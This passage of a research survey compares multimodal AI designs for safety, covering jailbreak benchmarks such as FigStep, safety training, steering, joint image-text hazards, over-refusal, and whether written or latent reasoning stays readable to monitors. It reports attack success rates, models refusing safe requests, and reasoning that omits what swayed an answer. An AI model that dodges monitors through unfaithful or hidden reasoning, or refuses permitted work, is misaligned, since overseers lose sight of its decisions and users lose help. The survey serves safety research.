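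The most serious problem is that *DeepSight* doesn't compare versions of the same model with and without reasoning training. Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct, the version of Qwen3-VL without long reasoning, is one of the two models that represent the highest safety tier, while Kimi-VL-Thinking is in the lowest. The safest and least safe models were 33 points apart, so moving one model between the groups could erase the reasoning group's 2.5-point lead. Closed models also scored 5.5 points higher than open ones on average, which alone could explain the lead if the reasoning group contains more closed models. *DeepSight* is evidence that current reasoning models are not generally less safe than other models, but it can't show how reasoning training affected any of them.

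#### Evidence from 2026 models

Some recent reasoning models, including small ones, refuse openly harmful requests very reliably. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* reports that Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking refused between 96.8% and 98.5% of such requests, whether they came with no image, a blank image, a harmful image or any of five other kinds of image. It also refused 2.7% of safe requests without an image and 17.5% of those with a harmful image. The comparison does not include a version of this model without reasoning training, and the requests were not disguised, which makes this an easier test than FigStep.

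*DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison, using 195 everyday conversations with photographs. In each, the user has a legitimate goal, but an earlier step makes a later request dangerous. For example, someone puts raw chicken on a cutting board and later asks about preparing tomatoes on it, without saying they washed the board. To count as safe, a model has to address the specific risk, so a general warning or a bare refusal fails.

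The reasoning version, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, handled 6.2% of the 195 conversations safely, compared with 2.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a difference of about six conversations. Both versions stayed below 10% even when human-written descriptions replaced the photographs, so poor vision is not the main reason for their low scores.

Much stronger models did far better. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.7% and GPT-6 Sol 92.5%, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 55.0%. Claude Opus 5.5 was also the judge and may have favoured its own answers, although Deng and colleagues checked its judgments against human ones on 300 conversations. These scores make it implausible that reasoning about images is inherently unsafe, but finding out whether reasoning training helped would require comparing the same models with and without it.

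### Fine-tuning on reasoning about safety

Lou and colleagues tried to repair the damage by training models on examples that reason about safety. They built a dataset called TiS, short for "Think in Safety", in four steps:

1. They selected examples from two existing safety datasets, VLGuard and SPA-VL, and balanced the topics. These datasets pair images and requests with short safe responses.
2. Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote a detailed caption of each image.
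3. DeepSeek-R1 received the caption and explicit safety guidelines for the subject, such as law or medicine. It then wrote out reasoning that applied them.
4. Another language model and human annotators removed faulty reasoning and phrases such as "according to the caption".

The training data came from a cascade. Lou and colleagues chose a text-only model for the reasoning because multimodal reasoning models had safety problems of their own and closed models don't show their reasoning.

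They fine-tuned R1-Onevision and LLaVA-CoT on TiS, both with the reasoning and with the answers alone. The first three tests give attack success rates, where lower is safer, and on the last two higher is safer:

| Model | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreakV | SIUO | MSSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 72.2 | 79.6 | 32.1 | 17.3 | 48.9 |
| with TiS, answers only | 20.8 | 16.4 | 0.0 | 63.5 | 63.9 |
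| with TiS, full | 15.8 | 21.8 | 0.0 | 71.3 | 66.3 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 84.8 | 72.3 | 33.6 | 27.0 | 51.7 |
| with TiS, answers only | 28.6 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 67.7 | 54.0 |
| with TiS, full | 12.2 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 74.9 | 59.2 |

The gains are large, but most of them don't depend on the reasoning. On SIUO, R1-Onevision improved by 54 points when trained on the full dataset and by 46 when trained on the answers alone. On MM-SafetyBench, including the reasoning made both models slightly less safe, because it sometimes led them to treat a harmful request as neutral. Including the reasoning is still useful, because models trained on answers alone often replied only that they couldn't help, which is safe but leaves the user without an explanation or an alternative.

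TiS improved safety much less in the test by Deng and colleagues, where it raised the share of conversations that Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct handled safely from 2.9% to 7.9%. VLGuard lowered the share to 1.9% and almost eliminated helpful answers. Training examples with one image and one request may not teach a model to remember what happened in earlier turns.

### Steering the first reasoning steps

Retraining may not be necessary if a reasoning model can still produce safe responses and simply rarely does. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models*, tested this idea in February 2026 with a method that works while the model is writing:

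1. The reasoning model proposes its next step.
2. A separate safety model, Llama Guard 3, scores the reasoning so far from −1 to 1.
3. If the score is 0 or higher, the model continues. If it is lower, the system rejects the step, inserts the words "Wait, think safely" and has the model try again.

The wording matters, because the phrase has to redirect harmful reasoning without disrupting the model more than necessary. Ghosal and colleagues wrote this as

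$$\min_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big[R(z) \geq \tau \mid x, s\big] \geq \rho$$

where $x$ is the request and the reasoning so far, $s$ the inserted phrase, $z$ the next step and $R(z)$ its safety score. $\pi$ is the model's probability distribution over next steps, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the phrase shifts it. The chosen phrase is the one that shifts the model least while making a safe step (a score of at least $\tau$) sufficiently likely, with probability $\rho$ or more. GPT-4 suggested the candidate phrases. "Wait, think again" failed to bring the score above the threshold, so an explicit mention of safety seems to be necessary.

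The average attack success rate fell from 44.0% to 5.3%, while accuracy on MathVista stayed at about 63.5%. R1-Onevision's rate on Hades, a benchmark of image-based attacks, fell from 69.1% to 5.7%. The test was strict, because an attack counted as successful if any of three responses contained harmful content in either the reasoning or the answer.

Most of the benefit came from the beginning of the reasoning. Ghosal and colleagues found that allowing the phrase in only the first one to three steps was usually enough, and the rest of the reasoning tended to stay safe. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) similarly reports that models often settle on refusing or complying early in their reasoning.

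In the three models tested, even the best of 20 candidate steps stayed below the safety threshold without the phrase, but two candidates were enough to reach it with the phrase. The models could still respond safely but were very unlikely to do so without it. Suppressing the reasoning reduced attack success only to 31.1% and lowered accuracy on MathVista by 9 points. The written reasoning is therefore not the only source of danger, which again suggests that training changed the model's underlying tendency to comply.

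The method has weaknesses that these scores don't capture. Ghosal and colleagues chose the phrase using 500 examples from the same four benchmarks they tested it on, so it may work less well against unfamiliar attacks. MathVista is also a poor test of needless refusals, since few mathematics questions look dangerous. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* warns that current defences may mainly make models refuse more often, without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

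Steering also depends on the safety model finding something wrong with the reasoning. If the reasoning model overlooks the towel beside the flame and writes only about simmering times, the safety model would probably not intervene. TiS is at least meant to train the reasoning model to look for the hazard.

### Text-only reasoners can lose refusals too

None of these studies measures the safety of a cascade with a text-only reasoner, so the safety losses in end-to-end reasoning models don't show that a cascade would be safer. Even the caption test by Lou and colleagues used only end-to-end models. *DeepSight* reports higher safety rates for text-only models than for end-to-end models, but it used different tests for the two groups.

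The reasoner in a cascade usually goes through reasoning training of its own. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without written reasoning. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe final answers to harmful requests at all four sizes:

| Model | Reasoning off (%) | Reasoning on (%) |
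|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3 | 20.0 |

Qwen3-8B is the reasoner in the main version of RAPID and in *SeeingEye*. Its rate of unsafe answers rises only slightly when it writes out its reasoning, but a cascade built on it starts with a model that gave unsafe answers to about a fifth of these requests. Because the same network was tested with and without written reasoning, the comparison isolates the effect of writing the reasoning out. It does not measure how reasoning training had already changed the network.

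OLMo 3, an open family of language models, allows a better test of the effect of training because its developers made an ordinary and a reasoning version from the same base model. Latif and colleagues found that the reasoning version gave unsafe answers more often on two benchmarks, at 7.6% compared with 3.9% on one and 15.3% compared with 9.8% on the other. The training data also differed, so reasoning may not be the whole cause. *DeepSight* found little overall difference between reasoning and ordinary text-only models, although those models weren't matched pairs.

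Developers can repair a text-only reasoner as well. *ThinkSafe* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on safety examples the model had generated itself. The rate of harmful responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful text requests, fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, and average accuracy on reasoning tests rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. Using the repaired model as the reasoner in a cascade could restore refusals, but only when the text description it receives includes the harm.

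## Harm that appears only when image and text are read together

Suppose someone tells a household robot to turn on the microwave, and the robot's camera shows a knife inside. This is joint harm, because neither the request nor the picture of a knife would be a reason to refuse on its own. Training a model to refuse openly harmful text gives little protection, since nothing in the request's wording triggers a refusal.

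In a cascade, the reasoner can take the knife in the microwave into account only if the description includes it. A general caption might list only the microwave, the worktop and a kettle. A query-aware description is more likely to include the knife, but because the request refers to the microwave and not its contents, the describer may report only the buttons and whether the door is shut. To include the knife, it has to consider what could go wrong, which is part of the reasoner's job. An end-to-end model has the knife in its input, but it must still treat the contents as relevant, recognise the knife, identify metal in a microwave as dangerous, and give that danger more weight than a routine instruction.

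### Knowing what to look for

The microwave example comes from MSSBench. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this benchmark, which has 1,960 request-image pairs. Half of the images show a safe situation and half a dangerous one. For example, a question about how to practise running comes with either a clear walkway or the edge of a cliff. A cascade whose descriptions always omit the detail that shows whether the situation is safe scores only 50%, however good its reasoner is, which is the same score as a model that treats every image alike.

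The table shows the percentage of cases that four of the eight tested models handled correctly.

| Model | Chat, safe | Chat, dangerous | Household task, safe | Household task, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.8 | 43.5 | 98.4 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.5 | 34.3 | 98.8 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 98.8 | 19.8 | 99.7 | 3.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 99.1 | 1.7 | 99.2 | 1.6 |

These models are old, and the *DailySafe* scores of 2026 models suggest that the best systems now do far better. The experiments on why the models failed are more useful today.

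In some experiments, models received both an image and a caption and judged whether the user's intention was safe. In chat, open models improved when given their own captions, which sometimes mentioned the deciding detail that the models had ignored when judging from the image alone. On household tasks, both open and commercial models did worse with their own captions because these contained too much irrelevant detail. Captions written by hand, such as "A knife is in the microwave", helped both groups. The models always had the image as well, so these results show the effect of adding a description but not of replacing the image with one.

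Zhou and colleagues also divided the work into steps. For household tasks, one agent works out which object decides whether the task is safe, and a second judges the task with that object in mind. The second agent has the image, so this isn't a cascade in the strict sense. They then replaced parts of the process with correct information, which changed accuracy as follows:

| Information supplied | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
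|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1 | 69.0 |
| What to check | 76.3 | 82.2 |
| What is actually there | 83.6 | 87.1 |

Telling the models what to check improved their scores by 13 to 14 points, and also telling them what the image showed added only 5 to 7 more. The remaining errors, 13 to 16 points, occurred even though the models had the decisive fact in words. A more accurate describer would therefore fix the smallest part of the problem. A cascade might gain more if the reasoner first listed what could make the request dangerous and then asked the describer about each item. Systems such as *SeeingEye* already allow follow-up questions, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this approach with a text-only reasoner.

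### Right about each part, wrong about the pair

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tested joint harm on a larger scale. Its benchmark pairs 8,187 real photographs with written queries. Human annotators rated the photograph alone, the text alone and the pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content touches on a harmful subject without harmful intent, as educational material often does. In one pair, a photograph of a rooftop comes with the words "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Each part is harmless, but together they suggest that someone may be thinking of suicide.

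The study covers 17 models and compares five of them on different kinds of pair. When the photograph, the text and the pair were all unsafe, those five chose the right label about 90% of the time. When the photograph and text were each safe but the pair was unsafe, they were right between 20% and 55% of the time. Random guessing among three labels would be right 33% of the time, so the weakest model did worse than chance, probably because the two safe parts biased it towards answering "safe".

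In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had labelled both the photograph and the text correctly when it received them separately. Palaskar and colleagues conclude that these errors can't come from weak image encoders and must arise when the model combines the parts. That conclusion is too strong, because a correct label for the image doesn't show that the model detected the detail that the danger depends on. "Safe" is the right label for the rooftop photograph whether or not the model detected how close the camera is to the edge. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask the model about that detail directly.

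Palaskar and colleagues also told models to assess the image, then the text, then the combination, before choosing a label. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.3% to 56.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 49.4% to 52.1%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-32B each lost more than a percentage point. Spelling out the intermediate steps seems to help weaker models, as the captions did in MSSBench, and to add little for stronger ones.

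### When the text gives the danger away

Many older tests of image safety don't require a model to use the image at all. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSBench*, call this problem visual safety information leakage. For an image $I$, a text $T$ and a judge $J$ that labels inputs safe or unsafe, an unsafe pair leaks if

$$J(T, I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe}$$

When the text reveals the harmful request by itself, it is enough to justify a refusal. For example, "How do I set up an online gambling site?" makes the user's request clear without the accompanying picture of a casino.

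Hu and colleagues measured leakage with Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model trained to classify unsafe content. These are percentages of all pairs in each collection:

| Collection | Pair judged unsafe | Pair and text alone both judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.8 | 54.4 |
| JailBreakV, undisguised requests | 65.4 | 65.0 |
| HarmBench, image section | 30.9 | 30.0 |
| VLSafe | 91.4 | 91.1 |

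A judge that barely used the image would also produce this pattern. With GPT-4o as judge, the gap between the columns grew to as much as 5 points, but the text alone was still enough in at least 92% of the unsafe pairs. SafeBench is the question set behind FigStep, and in the pairs that Hu and colleagues describe, the text repeats the harmful request. The result therefore doesn't apply to versions of FigStep that put the request only in the image.

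To build VLSBench, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful questions until the wording no longer revealed the danger. They then filtered out image-question pairs that had become safe or no longer matched, which left 2,241. One pair combines an image of drugs and syringes with a question about how much to use for fast results "with this equipment". Some of the images are harmful on their own, so the benchmark also covers harm that doesn't depend on reading the image and text together. A response counts as safe if it refuses or gives an adequate warning. GPT-4o's responses were safe 21.4% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 49.8%.

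Leakage makes safety training on text alone look better than it is. Hu and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on about 3,000 text examples with models fine-tuned on a similar number of examples with images. The table gives the percentage of safe responses.

| Model | Training | VLSafe (leaks) | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None added | 25.3 | 6.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Text only | 99.6 | 14.0 |
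| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Images and text | 96.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None added | 77.5 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Text only | 99.9 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Images and text | 99.2 | 78.4 |

Text-only training falls 7 to 11 points behind training with images on VLSBench, although it appears to be a complete solution on VLSafe. LLaVA remains unsafe on VLSBench with either method. The Qwen result is less unfavorable to text-only training, which achieved about five-sixths of the improvement that training with images did. Some of that improvement may come from the model becoming more cautious in general, which VLSBench can't detect because all its image-text pairs are unsafe.

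#### What leakage means for caption-based protection

The leakage in VLSafe confirms that ECSO's 71-point gain there is not evidence that a description can convey a danger. For the typographic images in FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, a describer only has to copy out the harmful phrase. Neither VLSafe nor these images require the describer to decide which ordinary object matters. Lou and colleagues did test captions on joint harm, using SIUO, and the results there were mixed.

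### Captions in place of images on VLSBench

Hu and colleagues also tested a cascade by giving image captions to text-only models. They used 200 image-text pairs from VLSBench in which the text doesn't reveal the harmful content of the image. The table shows the percentage of safe responses.

| Model | Image | Question only | Question and caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 16.0 | 29.5 | 22.5 |
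| InternVL2.5-8B | 17.0 | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (text-only) | – | 13.5 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (text-only) | – | 20.5 | 33.5 |

Adding captions raised the two text-only models' scores by 8.5 and 13 points over the question alone, so the captions conveyed some of the danger. Llama with captions also scored higher than either end-to-end model with images. But it still responded unsafely to two-thirds of the pairs, and its lead could be due to its different language model.

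Hu and colleagues conclude that end-to-end models are safer with captions than with images. Their results don't support this as a general claim, because InternVL2.5 became less safe with captions. Qwen2-VL gave 13 more safe responses out of 200 with captions, but it gave even more with neither image nor caption. In that case the input contained no danger to detect, and most of the "safe" responses were refusals, perhaps because the question referred to a missing picture.

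Instructions had a much larger effect than captions. On 500 pairs, a safety prompt raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 6.6% to 44.5% with the image still in the input. This makes it even less clear how much of ECSO's gain came from its own safety instruction.

### Harm mainly in the image or mainly in the words

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of risk across 100,440 image-text pairs in ten languages. In image-dominant pairs, the image carries most of the harm and the text is mild. In text-dominant pairs, the text is openly harmful and the image shows a related but harmless scene. Across seven open model families, the average attack success rate was 32.3% on image-dominant pairs and 47.2% on text-dominant ones.

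These models do not necessarily handle harmful images better. A model has to understand the image to do harm with an image-dominant request, and one that misreads it may give a harmless answer by accident. Attack success was 21.2% for pictures without words, 35.5% for images of harmful phrases, and 40.1% for images with both. Shi and colleagues describe one case in which a model complied with an English request but misread the Arabic version and gave an irrelevant answer, which counted as safe.

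The scoring may also lower the image-dominant rate. For these pairs, the judge's prompt includes the question and the answer but not the image. Advice such as "yes, press start" would look safe without the image of the knife.

For stronger models, whether image-dominant or text-dominant attacks succeed more often depends on the language. Shi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemini 3. In English and Chinese, the average attack success rate was 25.0% on image-dominant pairs and 17.6% on text-dominant ones. In the other eight languages, it was 21.9% and 29.8%. A good describer might therefore help a strong model in English by moving the harm into text, which the model refuses more reliably. In Finnish or Arabic, the same step could make attacks more successful unless the describer wrote in English. Shi and colleagues did not test either arrangement.

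Harmless images also made attacks more successful. When Shi and colleagues removed the image from text-dominant requests in English and Chinese, the average attack success rate of three models fell from 43.8% to 19.1%. With random noise in place of the image, the rate was 34.4%, so part of the effect comes from having any image at all, as with the blank images in *The Uncontrolled Variable*. But part of the drop may have occurred because some of the questions refer to the picture and make less sense without it.

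### Hazards that the advice would create

In the microwave example, the danger is already in the picture, but sometimes it arises only if the user follows the advice. Suppose a photograph shows a basin of bleach solution, and the user asks what to add to remove limescale. Vinegar is a common answer, but mixing it with bleach releases toxic chlorine gas. A describer would have to mention the bleach before anyone proposed adding anything to it.

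For *OOD-MMSafe*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 455 pairs to test whether models foresee such consequences. Gemini 3 Pro failed to identify the hazard in 29.7% of them, GPT-5.1 in 34.5% and Qwen3-VL-4B in 67.5%. (The abstract attributes the 67.5% to a closed model, but the worst closed model in the results, Doubao-1.6, failed in 61.5%.) These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers deliberately kept cases that leading models got wrong in the final selection.

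Comparisons within the benchmark are more informative. GPT-5.1's failure rate fell to 1.5% when the questions stated a malicious intention, and to 7.7% when the questions stayed innocent but the model received a written safety policy for the relevant category of harm. With such a policy, Gemma 3 12B's failure rate fell from 53.6% to 2.9%. The models evidently had much of the knowledge and visual ability they needed but didn't use them unprompted. This agrees with the results on household tasks in MSSBench, where telling models what to check helped most. In ordinary use, however, nobody tells the model which category of harm to expect.

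#### Training a model to apply the policy unprompted

Wen and colleagues propose a training method, CASPO, that aims to make the policy unnecessary. It combines reinforcement learning on whole responses with a score for each token. If $C$ is the safety policy, $s_t$ the input and the response so far, and $a_t$ the next token, the score is

$$r_t = \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, C) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

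where $\pi$ gives the model's probability for the token. The score is positive for tokens that become more likely when the model has the policy. CASPO then combines the rescaled score $\hat{r}_t$ with the rescaled reward for the whole response, $\hat{R}$:

$$A_t = \hat{R}\,\big(1 + \lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}(\hat{R})\,\hat{r}_t\big)$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5. In a good response with $\hat{R} = 1$, a token with $\hat{r}_t = 1$ gets a weight of 1.5 and a token with $\hat{r}_t = -1$ gets 0.5. In a bad response with $\hat{R} = -1$, the same tokens get −0.5 and −1.5. The weighting therefore reinforces wording that the policy favours more strongly in good responses and penalises it less in bad ones.

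CASPO cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's failure rate from 82.6% to 7.3% and Qwen3-VL-4B's from 67.5% to 5.7%. Standard preference training on an existing safety dataset raised Qwen3-VL-4B's failure rate to 78.7%. The token scores seem to matter, since Qwen3-VL-4B still failed in 28.0% of cases when training used only the reward for whole responses.

About a quarter of CASPO's training examples came from the same process that produced the benchmark, so scores on other tests are better evidence of general improvement. On SIUO, the share of safe responses rose from 34.3% to 88.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 68.9% to 89.8% for Qwen3-VL-4B. SIUO doesn't measure whether the trained models also warn about dangers that aren't there.

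### Refusing or warning when the situation is safe

A model can score well on some benchmarks for joint harm by labelling every image-text pair unsafe, because those benchmarks contain only unsafe pairs. In VLSU's comparison with two such older benchmarks, GLM-4.1V-Thinking correctly labelled 95.7% of MM-SafetyBench and 99.5% of MSTS as unsafe. Its accuracy was only 40.8% on VLSU, where two-thirds of the pairs are safe or borderline.

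Instructions can shift a model from one error to the other. Palaskar and colleagues told two models to be either harmless or helpful and measured how often they refused:

| Model and instruction | Safe (%) | Borderline (%) | Unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5, harmless | 34.7 | 62.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 1.5, helpful | 4.6 | 10.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, harmless | 12.9 | 23.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, helpful | 22.7 | 30.7 | 57.5 |

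Instructing Gemini to be helpful eliminated most of its needless refusals but made it accept many more unsafe requests. The same instruction made both errors more common in Qwen, so it doesn't trade one error for the other in every model.

Explicit reasoning about safety can also make models overcautious. In MSSBench, asking models to classify each request as safe or unsafe helped them recognise danger, but it also made them more likely to flag safe situations as dangerous. GPT-4o, for instance, flagged turning on a tap as a possible cause of injury because a knife lay on the sink. According to *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), *MOSSBench* tests for this error with harmless requests that models wrongly refuse in certain visual contexts.

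Researchers also have to decide whether an unnecessary warning counts as an error. Lou and colleagues found that MSSBench's automatic scoring marked some helpful answers on safe images as wrong because they included safety advice. One such answer recommended a heavy-duty drill and reminded the user to work safely. Lou and colleagues instead had three human raters check for excessive refusal on safe images and for recognition of the risk on dangerous ones. Differences in scoring may explain why they report about 50% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MSSBench, while Wen and colleagues report 66.1%.

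A cascade needs detailed descriptions to avoid this error as well. The caption "a microwave and a knife" could describe a knife inside the microwave or one lying safely beside it. Given only that caption, the reasoning model would warn either in both cases or in neither. It needs the knife's position to respond correctly to both, but captions often leave out spatial relations.

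## What a person or monitor can read in each design

A person can check why a system judged a kitchen to be safe by reading what it wrote before it answered. A monitor, which may be a person or another model, reads this text across many conversations to look for signs of danger. Both can rely on the text less if visual information can also reach the answer without passing through it.

### The description as a record

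In a cascade, the reasoner works only from the question and a description of the image. The description is therefore a complete record of what the reasoner received from the image, which makes faults easier to locate. If the image shows a towel and the description omits it, a reader knows that the reasoner did not take the towel into account.

This holds only if the log contains every message. In *SeeingEye*, that includes the replies to follow-up requests, and in RAPID, it includes the tentative solution. In *Be My Eyes*, the describer states the final answer while it still has the image, so the log doesn't cover the last step.

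The record doesn't show whether the description is true or why the describer chose those words. The describer is usually an end-to-end model, so factors it never mentions can sway its description, just as they can sway such a model's answer. If a describer tends to treat expensive kitchens as safe, it might write "a well-kept kitchen with a pan on the hob". The reader would see the exact words that influenced the reasoner, but not the bias that led to them.

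Training could also give some wordings an effect on the reasoner that a person wouldn't expect. RAPID rewards a description when the reasoner answers correctly from it, and SafeCap bases its reward partly on whether two models agree about safety. Neither reward depends on how a person would understand the text. A private code is still unlikely in these two systems because the reasoner's parameters stay fixed, so it can't learn one.

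### Reasoning that omits what moved the answer

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) tests one part of faithfulness, which is whether a model's reasoning mentions a bias that changed its answer. A bias here is any feature of the input that systematically shifts answers for reasons unrelated to the correct answer.

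Their main test used 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph is closer to the camera, with a coloured box around each object. They placed three kinds of bias in the text and a rough equivalent of each in the image:

| Kind of bias | In the text | In the image |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | A sentence that suggests an answer | The hint written on the picture |
| Marking | Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
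| Position | The options in a different order | The objects with left and right swapped |

Each question had one version in which the bias favoured the right answer and one in which it favoured the wrong answer. The difference in accuracy between the two sets is the accuracy gap. To rule out chance, Balasubramanian and colleagues used McNemar's test:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}$$

Here $a$ is the number of pairs the model got right only when the bias pointed to the correct answer, and $b$ is the number it got right only when the bias pointed to a wrong one. With $a = 20$ and $b = 8$ over 100 questions, the gap is 12 points and $\chi^2$ is about 5.1, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

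For the biases that passed, the analysis covered the pairs in which the model's answer had followed the bias. GPT-4.1 classified the reasoning as relying on the bias, mentioning it but setting it aside, or never mentioning it. Only reasoning that relied on the bias counted as faithful.

Ordinary end-to-end models almost never mentioned the bias, and neither did models fine-tuned on worked reasoning. The models in the reinforcement-learning group (QVQ-72B, o4-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5) mentioned it much more often, but less often when it was in the image than in the text. They hardly ever mentioned a thicker box or the left-right position of the objects, even when these changed the answer. Giving models 25 worked examples that all followed the bias did not make them mention it more often.

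The difference between training methods is less certain than the difference between images and text. The reinforcement-learning group contains a 72-billion-parameter model and three commercial ones, so size or other differences in training could explain its higher rates. Balasubramanian and colleagues also count VLM-R1 as a fine-tuned model, although its developers describe it as "R1-style", which suggests reinforcement learning.

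#### Gender and hair, birds and backgrounds

A second test used biases that models already had. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model had to say whether a person was blond. More of the women than the men are blond, so a model may use gender as a shortcut. In Waterbirds, it had to tell water birds from land birds, and the background was sometimes misleading. The table shows the accuracy gap in percentage points and the percentage of cases in which the reasoning cited the shortcut as a reason.

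| Model | Hair: gap | Hair: gender given as a reason | Birds: gap | Birds: background given as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 10 | 0 | 23 | 88 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 7 | 0 | 59 | 94 |
| o4-mini | 7 | 0 | 11 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 0 | 7 | 70 |

In all 12 models, the rate for gender was at most 1%, while the rate for backgrounds ranged from 41% to 94%. Both shortcuts are in the image, so the contrast can't come from the difference between images and text. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. For example, a lake is a sensible clue to the kind of bird, but a person's gender is a poor reason to call their hair blond.

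How often a model mentions a cue is a poor measure of how much the cue matters. Gender shifted accuracy on the hair questions by at most 10 points, so it probably had no effect on most answers, and a model that reported every influence would still have mentioned it rarely. A mention rate of zero with a 10-point gap does suggest that some explanations left out gender's influence. The bird results show the opposite problem, because Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the background in 70% of cases although it changed accuracy by only 7 points.

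A cascade would make the gender shortcut easier to investigate if the description were "a woman with light hair", because the reader could change "woman" to "man" and run the reasoner again. If the describer instead produced "blond hair" because the face looked female, the description would not show that gender had influenced the word "blond".

#### Sudden reversals

Some models reasoned towards the right answer and then gave the other one. In one example, the model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Balasubramanian and colleagues call this "inconsistent" reasoning. Such reversals were more common when the bias pointed to the wrong answer, so a monitor could treat a sudden reversal as a warning even when the reasoning never mentions a bias. But they were less frequent when the biases were in images, and rare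 in the tests with hair and birds, so this warning would miss many visual biases.

#### The same weakness in text-only reasoners

A cascade's reasoner can also fail to mention what influenced its answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues gave text-only models worked examples with a hidden pattern. From easiest to hardest to notice, the patterns were cultural references or alarming wording, an asterisk after each correct option, and the correct option always coming first. Reasoning models mentioned the easier patterns somewhat more often than ordinary models did, but both rarely mentioned the order of the options.

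In a cascade, a reader can at least test for such influences by editing the text, as in the example with "woman". With an end-to-end model, the reader has to guess which visual feature mattered and then edit the photograph without changing anything else.

Outsiders can't read the original reasoning of some commercial models. OpenAI gave Balasubramanian and colleagues only a "detailed summary" of o4-mini's reasoning, and they had to prompt Gemini to write its reasoning into the answer. A summary may drop a mention of a bias, so these models may mention biases more often than the study found. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

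### Latent visual reasoning

Latent visual reasoning takes some intermediate steps out of text altogether. The model carries them out in internal vectors, which could in principle hold shapes and positions that are hard to put into words. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, built such a model from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It works like this:

1. The model receives the image and the question and begins to write ordinary text.
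2. At a point that the model itself determines, it produces a marker that opens a latent block.
3. In ordinary writing, the network uses its last-layer vector $h_t$ to choose a word, and the embedding of that word becomes the next input. Inside the block, the network skips the word and takes $h_t$ itself as the next input.
4. After a preset number of vectors, from 8 to 16 in the main tests, the program inserts a closing marker and the model returns to text.

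Suppose the model writes that it needs to check the area around the flame, takes ten latent steps, and then writes that the pan is fine. Anything it worked out about the towel is in the ten vectors those steps produced. A fuller log would not help, because the model never put these steps into words.

#### How Monet learns to do this

Nobody can write correct latent vectors by hand, so Wang and colleagues derive them from helper images, such as an enlarged crop or a diagram with an extra line. They collected about 125,000 worked examples that mix text with helper images. They used only questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong from the original image and a larger model got right from the helper images alone.

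In the first stage, the model learns to use the helper images. In the second, it produces latent vectors that can draw on a helper image, but the text that follows can't. Training pushes the internal representations of key words in that text towards what they would be if the helper image were available, so the latent vectors have to supply the missing information. In the third stage, the model learns to produce similar vectors without any helper image.

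Reinforcement learning comes last and needs a special method. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes the words of a successful response more probable, but a latent vector has no probability. Wang and colleagues treat it as a random draw from a bell curve centred on the vector that the current model would produce, which gives the ratio

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_{\text{old}} - h_\theta \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

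where $h_{\text{old}}$ is the vector from a sampled response, $h_\theta$ is the current model's vector and $\sigma$ sets the width of the curve. When the response earned an above-average reward, training raises $r$ by pulling $h_\theta$ towards $h_{\text{old}}$.

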